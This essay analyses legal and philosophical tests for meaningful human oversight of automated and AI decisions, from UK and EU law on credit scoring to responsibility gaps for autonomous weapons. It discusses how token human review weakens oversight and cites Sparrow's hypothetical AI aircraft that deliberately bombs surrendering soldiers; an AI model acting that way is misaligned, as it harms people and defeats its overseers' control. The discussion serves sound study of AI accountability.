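Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify which cases count as meaningful involvement through regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament.

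Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, where the absence of a human may make the decision unlawful from the start. A British company may let a computer make significant decisions alone, without needing one of Article 22's three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records or relies on certain public-interest grounds. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention afterwards and contest the result.

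In guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said that meaningful review requires more than routinely applying the system's recommendation. Reviewers should weigh up the recommendation, consider all the data the system used and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* reported that the regulator planned updated guidance for spring 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to human review in Britain, says that review must be timely, meaningful, competent and "more than a token gesture". None of this advice sets a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of disagreement with the system.

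The same Act contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer clicked "accept" on every case without reading it, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the officer had the opportunity to reject them. Some weapons rules have the same weakness, because a means of recall lets an operator intervene but does not show that anyone considered using it.

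### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, applies to high-risk systems whether or not a human approves each result. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or three per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

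The Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the loitering munition in the invented truck case. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but Article 14 does not yet apply to them. The requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them shortly before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act.

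Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right that might satisfy Metikoš. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if a human made the decision. The law firm Steptoe says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is outside those sections but depends on their definition of high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

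A duty to design for oversight suits a system that produces one score at a time better than an AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing each step would remove the reason for using an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern would catch some harms too late. They propose that before the agent starts, the person in charge should set rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human. That person would then inspect the agent's records and revise the rules. They think this approach is arguably compatible with Article 14. The officer in the truck case set limits in advance in much the same way.

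South Korea's AI framework act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's human oversight duties will begin. It treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use and requires companies to arrange human supervision and, as far as technically feasible, to explain results and the main criteria behind them. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A separate Korean data protection rule, similar to Article 22, lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them.

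### A clerk with 90 seconds

In a hypothetical example, a bank buys credit scores from an agency. A clerk sees each applicant's form, score and a recommendation to lend or refuse, and has 90 seconds to decide, which comes to 320 files in an eight-hour day. The clerk overrides one recommendation in 400. One applicant has a low score because the agency attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her record, and the clerk accepts the recommendation to refuse her a loan.

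A low override rate proves little about the quality of human review unless someone knows how often the recommendations are wrong. Suppose a clerk overrides one loan recommendation in 400. If that was the only mistake, the review was perfect. If 20 of the files contained mistakes, the clerk missed at least 19. A regulator could estimate the error rate by giving a sample of the files to experienced lenders with as much time as they need.

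The CJEU's test for the agency differs because it depends on how closely the bank follows the score, whether or not the score is right. Suppose 100 of every 400 applicants have low scores and the clerk's one override approves one of them. The bank then refuses the other 99, which is surely "almost all cases". The agency's score would count as an automated decision even if the clerk caught every mistake.

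| Legal test | Probable result | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the agency | The score is an automated decision. | The agency needs an exception and must explain the score. |
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the bank | Uncertain. The clerk can override and sometimes does, but the bank would need evidence of what the clerk checks. | If the review is symbolic, the bank needs an exception and must explain the refusal. |
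| UK test of meaningful involvement | Uncertain. Heavy reliance on a score probably counts against the bank. | If the test is failed, she can make her case to a person and contest the refusal. |
| UK intelligence services test, if it covered loans | The decision is not entirely automated, because the clerk could have rejected the recommendation. | Nothing |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Article 14 depends on the system's design, and Article 26 on the clerk's training, authority and support. | An explanation under Article 86 |
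| South Korea's framework act | The company must provide human supervision. Having a clerk is a start, but 90 seconds may not be enough. | An explanation, as far as technically feasible |

In both cases marked uncertain, the bank has a better argument than Uber had. Four overrides a week show that the clerk has real authority and sometimes uses it. But 90 seconds is barely enough to read a form and consider the score, and it leaves no time to phone the applicant. Under the ICO's guidance, reviewers should consider all the data behind a recommendation, and this clerk cannot see any of the agency's data. A court that followed the Amsterdam appeal ruling would probably find the review symbolic, though experiments on how people supervise software could also influence the court.

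British law would let the bank stop reviewing every file and offer proper reviews on request. If it refuses 80 of the day's 320 applicants and four object, the clerk could spend two hours on each objection in the same eight-hour day. Two hours should be enough to discover that the debt belongs to somebody else. The other 76 refused applicants would get no human review, and some of them might have objected if they had known their records were wrong. Whether this is better for applicants depends on how clearly the bank explains its refusals and how easy it makes objecting.

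### Where these tests leave blame

Article 22 applies because of how an organisation made a decision, whether or not the decision was correct. A driver who did defraud Uber can still complain about a fully automated dismissal. If the clerk had studied the applicant's file for an hour without noticing that it included a stranger's debt, the refusal would be wrong but would fall outside Article 22. The applicant would have to use other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

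The applicant therefore has more protections against the bank if the clerk's review was symbolic than if it was meaningful, but the clerk also looks less responsible for the mistake. A bank that wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to exaggerate how much the clerk decides. The clerk might accept this until someone tries to assign blame for refusing the loan.

Data protection law makes the "controller" responsible, meaning the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must be able to show that it has complied, whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case, however, the test did affect which company had to answer, because treating the score as the decision brought the agency under Article 22. The test did not identify anyone at SCHUFA or the lender who had done wrong.

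The applicant might also get compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR makes a controller liable for damage caused by a breach, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In December 2023 the CJEU interpreted this as liability for fault, which is presumed until the controller disproves it. The applicant would still have to show that the breach caused her loss, which could be difficult if a careful human would have refused the loan anyway. If she succeeded, the company would have to pay, regardless of which employee was at fault.

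Baum and colleagues separate the duties of a person who oversees an AI system from that person's responsibility after something goes wrong. They also distinguish performing the role from holding it only on paper. With 90 seconds, the clerk may be unable to perform it. The manager who set that limit had an earlier and better chance to prevent the mistake, and may deserve more of the blame. Under Article 22, however, both would count as part of the bank, and a court could rule against the bank without dividing the blame between them.

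## Whether someone is always morally to blame

In the loan example, perhaps neither the clerk nor the manager deserves any blame. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether automated systems make such cases common and whether it would matter if they did.

Most accounts of moral responsibility require control and knowledge. People must be able to choose freely between real alternatives, and they must know the relevant facts or be able to find them out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has no control over the car. A nurse who injects a drug from a bottle that the factory mislabelled does not know what is in it. Neither deserves blame for the result, unless an earlier failure led to it, such as skipping the car's annual service.

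### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines prevent both conditions from being met. In his account, an operating manual passes control of an ordinary machine from the manufacturer to the user, because it tells the user what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implied manual. A user who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

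Suppose the Mars vehicle instead steers itself. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. Then it falls into a hole. The operator did not direct it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered after landing.

Matthias traced the problem to the way programmers build such systems. In an older program, they could inspect and correct every rule. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error, and if it keeps learning while in use, mistakes are a normal part of its operation. Matthias imagined a lift system that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer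 might prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. A human supervisor can do little if the machine has better information or acts too fast. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out that an army can prevent a weapon from learning during a mission. The munition in the truck case had a fixed target profile and attacked something that matched it. The careful officer did not know about the refugees, but a gunner firing at a distant truck might not have known about them either.

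One of Matthias's own examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, also raises a doubt. Its programmer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thought it unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the program's limits were clear beforehand and society had accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits. Yet the programmer knew that some healthy patients would be told they had cancer, but not which ones. Much of the later debate concerns whether that kind of knowledge is enough for responsibility.

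### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, credits the classic statement of the argument to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wants revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then rules out each candidate for responsibility:

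1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less they could predict or control its choices, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
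3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to deploy the weapon influenced its choice of target without determining it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it. Destroying it would be a punishment only if it could suffer, in a way that would make people pity it and feel that they had wronged it if it proved innocent.
5. There is no other plausible candidate, so nobody is responsible and using the weapon is wrong.

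Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect for the people an army kills. He argues that if no one answers for their deaths, the army treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

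Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but they do not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks that machines could likewise become too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for their actions, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. An army could still hold the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing the commander for something he or she could not control. Using the weapon would therefore be unfair either to its victims, if no one is held responsible, or to the commander.

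The third premise depends on a strong sense of autonomy. Sparrow accepts that the commander is responsible if a weapon is autonomous only in being somewhat unpredictable, as with long-range artillery whose shells may land off target. He put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that category. The loitering munition seems to belong there too, since it compares sensor readings with a profile and has no goals of its own. On Sparrow's view, then, the officer who launched it remains responsible for that decision. A weapon run by a more general AI system that made its own plans would be closer to the case he had in mind.

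### Responsibility for taking a risk

Some philosophers answer Sparrow by separating control over a particular outcome from control over a risk. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol does not control which target it attacks, but does control whether it might attack anything there. If the weapon then bombs a target, three claims cannot all be true: that the officer had no control over the bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the officer is responsible for the bombing. Sparrow rejects the third. His critics can reject it too and still hold the officer responsible for exposing everyone in the area to danger.

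Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge with their eyes closed does not control whether a brick hits a car, or which one, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. The same goes for the officer who saw a one-in-five chance of hitting refugees and launched anyway. It is harder to say what the careful officer did wrong. That officer also had control over a risk, but it was small and seemed reasonable, so the officer may be responsible for taking it without being to blame.

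Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible for some killings. One example is the 1993 abduction and murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys, if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they hold Joseph Kony responsible for the killings by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and sent out to kill, because he armed the children and put them under extreme pressure, knowing what was likely to follow. They argue that an army likewise prepares an autonomous weapon to kill and then sends it out, so the weapon's near-autonomy excuses no one.

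Simpson and Müller argue that sometimes nobody is to blame, and they use a bridge as an example. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind that happens once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to strengthen the bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level". For a malaria drug, it might allow one patient in 1,000 to suffer hallucinations. The company might owe those patients compensation but would not deserve blame for selling the drug.

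For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would set the permitted rate of attacks on civilians, engineers would have to keep the weapon within that rate, and commanders would have to respect the limits on its use. Each could be to blame for failing in their own duty. But if the rate allows the weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 fighters, and everyone has done their part, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death.

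This would be monstrous if any level of risk were acceptable, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They illustrate the first condition with 20 million people who each face a one-in-500,000 risk of death, or about 40 expected deaths. One policy would reduce the total to 11 but make the risk five times higher for a million people. Another would reduce it to 10 by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest. The first policy sacrifices some people for others, while the second helps everyone, though unequally. Autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy by removing the risk to one side's soldiers and reducing the risk to the other side's civilians.

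Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that some deaths may be no one's fault, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong. Their case depends on a comparison that may not yet be possible, since Bo doubts that anyone has the necessary figures on targeting errors. The result also depends on whether the comparison covers one strike or a whole war. If each strike becomes half as dangerous to civilians but the army launches three times as many, civilians face more danger overall.

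### Whether there is a gap, and whether it does harm

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) treats moral responsibility as a practice flexible enough to extend to new technologies. If blaming someone makes no sense, people can still demand an explanation or expect someone to put things right. That is true, but it may not satisfy those who believe there is a responsibility gap, because most of them were talking about blame. An explanation of the strike, for example, would not give the refugees' families anyone to blame.

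Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns people's readiness to prevent harm. An army that investigated the strike on the truck and published everything it found would have met the demand for public accountability, but there might still be nobody culpable.

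Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks people who believe in responsibility gaps to explain more precisely when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. He rejects the fear that gaps will have bad consequences and Sparrow's claim that they break the rules of just war. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly concludes that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2021) argues that people do not normally assume that someone is responsible for every event, and suggests that the distribution of risk may matter more.

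Sparrow can agree about single events. If a reliable missile fails once in 10,000 launches and kills a farmer, he would regret the death without condemning the missile. He objects to choosing a weapon knowing that most of its wrongful killings will have no culprit. The disagreement is then about whether victims have a claim to a culprit separate from their claim to safety. Königs and Müller seem right that it would be strange to accept a higher chance of being killed so that somebody could be blamed for it.

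Responsibility gaps may still have bad consequences. Fear of blame makes people careful, and an engineer who knows that nobody will be at fault may test less thoroughly. Compulsory compensation or a strict regulator can give people another reason to be careful, as with self-driving cars in Britain. Most armies have no such regulator, and their victims rarely receive compensation.

### Sharing the responsibility

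Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time, but Seumas Miller argues that responsibility can belong to several people together. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is laying a bomb. A drone flies over, analysts study its video and confirm the suspicion, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. No one killed the man alone. Each person intentionally did a part, believing that together they would achieve a shared end that depended on all of them having it. Miller calls this a joint action, in which each person is individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible with the others for the outcome.

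Miller extends this to weapons that behave unpredictably. Politicians and commanders who knew or should have known of the danger are morally responsible if the decision to deploy such a weapon has unjust results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Many people would therefore be responsible if an autonomous weapon mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one.

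This is a good answer to the claim that responsibility disappears when a task is spread among many people. Baum and colleagues make the same point by rejecting the idea that responsibility is a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the rest. A commander and a manufacturer can both be fully answerable for the same harm, and the remaining problem is deciding whom to question first.

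But Miller's definition fits a drone crew better than it fits everyone who helps to make an autonomous weapon. An engineer who wrote image-recognition software for farm machinery, years before an army bought it, did not share an end with the officer. And nobody in the truck case had killing refugees as an end. For accidental deaths, Miller has to rely on what people knew or should have known, so if they all took proper care, none of them is to blame individually, and treating them as a group does not create blame. He distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, and in such a case the members of the group might be responsible but not blameworthy.

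Miller's most practical suggestion is that institutions can create roles with new duties. People who take on these roles acquire moral responsibilities they did not have before. For example, an army could appoint someone to check each target profile against recent reports of civilian movements. If that person left a report unread, they would be to blame, whereas without the role there might have been nobody to blame.

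### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooked the possibility that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. A sufficiently high-ranking person could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

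People cannot make themselves guilty by agreeing to be. If a general promises to take the blame for a strike that nobody could have prevented, the promise does not make the general a worse person when the strike happens. But it may be fair to demand the general's resignation, since the general accepted that arrangement. This is close to liability without fault, except that the general could lose a career as well as money.

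In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener rejected the blank check and proposed that people can instead make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. A person who is answerable owes others an explanation but is not yet to blame. Kiener also helped develop "strict moral answerability" with Baum and colleagues. People have it because of their role, without having to volunteer, even if they made no mistake.

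Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so she cannot check each one. One day it sends a colleague's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She could not have foreseen that particular error, but they argue that she owes her colleague an answer because she could have taken precautions earlier against errors of that kind. She might show that what happened was acceptable, admit that it was wrong but explain why blaming her would be unfair, or have nothing to offer except an apology. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

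In the truck case, the careful officer therefore owes the families an account of the launch, even if it ends in an excuse. That account matters to people who, like Faisal bin Ali Jaber, want acknowledgement rather than money. But it fills the gap only for people who want an answer. If the officer's excuse is good, people looking for someone who deserves blame still haven't found one. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation.

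Other philosophers want people to accept blame as well, and call this a "moral gambit". Designers, developers and users who know that a weapon may behave unpredictably go ahead with it, and each accepts in advance that any bad result will count against their own moral character. Nobody can impose this on them through rank or a job description, and the army must fully inform them of the risks. On this view, people may take the gambit only with non-lethal weapons, because otherwise they would be gambling with other people's lives.

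Armies would find the condition of free acceptance hard to meet, because a lieutenant ordered to launch has little room to decline. The limit to non-lethal weapons is also hard to justify, since a gunner who fires a shell near a village risks lives too. Defenders of the gambit could reply that the gunner at least chose the target, whereas an autonomous weapon might select one that nobody intended. That reply is stronger for a weapon with unpredictable target recognition than for a munition that reliably finds army trucks.

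### The wish to punish

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may want to punish someone. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that people look for a wrongdoer when an agent causes serious harm. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and demand for retribution will grow. But robots are not fitting targets for it, and often their makers and users will not be either. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap.

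The retribution gap differs from the responsibility gap because it depends on what people feel as well as on what anyone deserves. If victims stopped wanting retribution, the gap would close even though no one else had become responsible. Danaher thought it might lead people to punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law. He also saw it as an opportunity for people who want criminal justice to rely less on retribution.

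The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a case for punishing the robot as one way to satisfy the demand for someone to blame. Sparrow had considered fines, confinement, electric shocks and destruction. He thought these might satisfy a wish for revenge but doubted that they would be punishment, since it is hard to imagine the machine suffering. An army that destroyed a cheap munition could also quickly replace it with an identical one.

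Danaher later became more open to some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from the idea that some decisions have no fully acceptable answer. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them. People may pretend there was a right answer, make the choice and live with it, or pass the choice to somebody else, who then bears the burden. If a machine decides, the doctor may be spared guilt without passing it to anyone else. Danaher thinks this can be an advantage, provided people accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

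The relief may be real, but somebody must still decide how the machine will rank patients. A hospital committee that tells it to prefer the young has already made a large part of the tragic choice. The argument also fits the truck case badly, because the officer there lacked information and did not face a dilemma. An officer deciding whether to attack a missile launcher beside a school would face one. But sparing officers the burden of such decisions could make them more willing to attack, and Sparrow would say that the people in the school are owed a decision-maker who feels that burden.

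### Whether a machine could be to blame

There would be no gap if the weapon could deserve blame. Müller describes four kinds of machine that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in 2006. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like the robot jockeys that replaced child riders in camel races. A safe autopilot is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers built safety into it. An explicit ethical agent works with moral considerations directly, for instance by estimating how much good or harm each option would do. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and reasonably justify them, as an average adult can. Only a full ethical agent is a moral agent in the sense that matters for blame.

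Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a less demanding standard for moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They counted even a mindless system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and its own rules, and can do moral good or harm. However, they separated moral agency from responsibility. People could correct or remove such a system without blaming it, so accepting this definition would still leave Sparrow's responsibility gap.

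Seumas Miller thinks that machines cannot meet the higher standard because they are not conscious, care about nothing, and cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. At best, in his view, a programmer can replace a moral rule with one that refers only to physical features. For example, a weapon might follow an instruction to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with no other figures nearby. If it learned to follow this instruction more accurately, it would kill fewer civilians without understanding why that was better. Much of Miller's argument depends on the view that moral properties do not reduce to physical ones. Someone who rejects that view could ask why a human brain, which is also physical, can detect cruelty when a machine never could.

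Performance on moral questions is some evidence, but not decisive. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical cases but struggled to pick out what mattered morally from a lot of irrelevant detail. An officer reading intelligence reports has to pick out what matters in this way. Later models may do it well, but Miller would still say that they lacked understanding, and Sparrow would still ask whether they could suffer. Sparrow believed that machines would never meet his conditions. He noted that other writers expected conscious machines within the century, and that if they were right, armies would have to mourn lost machines as they do soldiers.

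We can decide who should answer for autonomous weapons now without settling any of this. A person who hires a killer is guilty of murder although the killer is a full moral agent, and a commander who sends out soldiers known to shoot prisoners shares the blame for what they do. Sparrow therefore seems wrong to assume that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. If a future weapon became a moral agent, it might be to blame, but so might the people who built and launched it. They are the only candidates if the weapon is just a machine.

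### When a law names somebody

A statute can fairly name a responsible person only if that person had some control and knowledge. Suppose a law requires prison for the launching officer whenever an autonomous weapon kills civilians. If nobody was to blame for the deaths, the law makes the officer a scapegoat, which is the injustice Sparrow feared. But an officer who ignored a clear warning is to blame even without the law, and the law then saves the court from searching for a culprit among everyone who worked on the weapon.

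When the law names someone as responsible, the consequences for that person matter as much as the naming itself. An innocent dog owner who has to pay under California's rule loses money but is not made a scapegoat. Prison and dishonourable discharge express blame, so the law can avoid much of the danger of scapegoating by reserving them for people who were at fault. It can still require people who were not at fault to explain what happened.

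A legislature can also create the kind of role Seumas Miller suggests, such as an officer who must review reports of civilian movements and cancel launches when necessary. But the law has to give that officer the time, information and authority to do the job, because someone allowed ten seconds for the review would be responsible in name only.

Who gets blamed also depends on who has the power to resist blame, and an officer or a clerk is much easier to punish than a large company or a rich person. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

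## What makes human control a moral judgement

Even if somebody is to blame for the strike on the truck, the third test still requires that someone made a moral judgement before the munition struck. Philosophers have tried to describe the kind of control that would meet this test. They require more than a legal test does, and they disagree about how close to the attack the judgement has to be.

### Tracking and tracing

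*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the account from which many later writers start. It adapts a theory of ordinary action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise the reason to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to go out. That failure is excusable because the fear prevents them from acting on the reason. A person who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has no such excuse, because they chose that method and know that others will hold them responsible for the result.

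Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for human control. Under one of them, which they call tracking, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be able to respond differently if the facts are different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

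The munition in the truck case would attack a truck whether it carried soldiers or refugees, so on its own it fails to track the difference. But the account covers the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines. If the officer had reliable traffic reports and would not have launched the munition on learning of refugees, the arrangement did respond to refugees, at least until the launch. After that, it responds only if somebody keeps watching and can recall the munition. Closing the roads to civilians would also help, without any change to the software. The same paper suggests separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

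The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits exactly but assume that the commanders are responsible for it. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Tracing fails here because nobody meets both requirements. A statute that named the commanders as responsible would not fix this, because they would still misunderstand what the weapon can do.

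Having control in this sense does not prevent a commander from committing an atrocity. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is guilty but meets both conditions. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it.

Tracing also demands less than the third test does, because it requires only that someone be in a position to understand. The officer who left the report about refugees unread was in that position. The two conditions ensure that there is an opportunity for moral judgement and a person who can fairly be blamed for wasting it, but they don't ensure that anyone makes the judgement.

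### Whose reasons, and what if they conflict?

Tracking leaves open whose reasons count, provided they are human. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp found a further problem, which *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* summarises. A motivating reason moves a person to act, such as a commander's wish for revenge. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, such as the presence of children in a truck. Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track normative reasons, since serving a commander's motives is a poor sort of control. But the children are a reason for everyone to hold fire. A munition that responded to them would be tracking the officer's reasons no more than a stranger's, and its response would not show who was responsible for it. Baum and colleagues accept that this is a difficulty for any theory that rests responsibility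 on tracking alone. Tracing is then needed to identify who is responsible.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons often fail to pick out one best action. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal either. Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages or bad conditions. The commander can negotiate or punish, and there is no common unit for weighing justice against deterrence or reconciliation. Kozlovski considers it absurd for a programmer to invent scores for them.

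Humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. Two conscientious officers could disagree about whether destroying a rocket launcher is worth a one-in-five chance of killing a family. If software makes this comparison, somebody must have already decided how much risk to civilians a given military advantage justifies, perhaps years earlier and with no particular case in mind.

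Kozlovski discusses a response from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that when reasons do not settle a choice, people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it. If Chang is right, moral judgement partly consists of making such commitments, and a better calculation would not make them for anyone.

Kozlovski also borrows the example of Herbert, an executive who rejects April's job application on the recommendation of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has no way of knowing this. It would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination. He cannot explain it, and nobody can infer his values from it. Yet the recorded decision is his, and a court might well hold his employer liable for it.

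### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, derive the human's role from three objections to autonomous weapons. First, the human should be a fail-safe who stops attacks that would break humanitarian law, such as those caused by recognition errors that a person would easily notice. Second, the human should be an anchor for legal accountability, so that a court has someone to try. Third, the human rather than a machine should be the moral agent who decides about other people's lives.

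They rank the ways of sharing control with a weapon, from most human control to least:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks according to goals set beforehand, with no further human part.

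Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception. Level 3 might be enough for a target that planners have already chosen, and level 4 for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. The munition in the truck case is at level 5, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control.

A treaty can specify these levels and an inspector can check them, but they describe who performs each task, not how well. Suppose a treaty required a named officer to approve every target, as at level 3. An army could comply with a screen that puts a green box round a truck and gives the officer three seconds to press a key. The log would record the officer's name, so a court would know whom to summon. But the officer would catch few mistakes and would have no time to make the moral judgement of whether attacking the truck was worth the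 danger to anyone nearby.

That officer may become what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for failures of the wider organisation. Just as a car's front end crumples to protect the passengers, the officer takes the blame that would otherwise fall on the manufacturer and the high command. The paper proposes giving humans control over a mission's purpose, its boundaries and the classifications that matter morally, and leaving a drone's individual movements to the machine.

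### Schwarz's three limits

Schwarz's doubts go further because they apply even to an army that sincerely wants its operators to think. In the 2018 post on the ICRC blog, Schwarz rejected the assumption that people simply use tools for purposes they already have. A smartphone, for example, changes what its owner pays attention to and what other people expect of its owner. Weapons that rely on AI may likewise change how their operators think about killing. Schwarz also identified three limits on what those operators can do.

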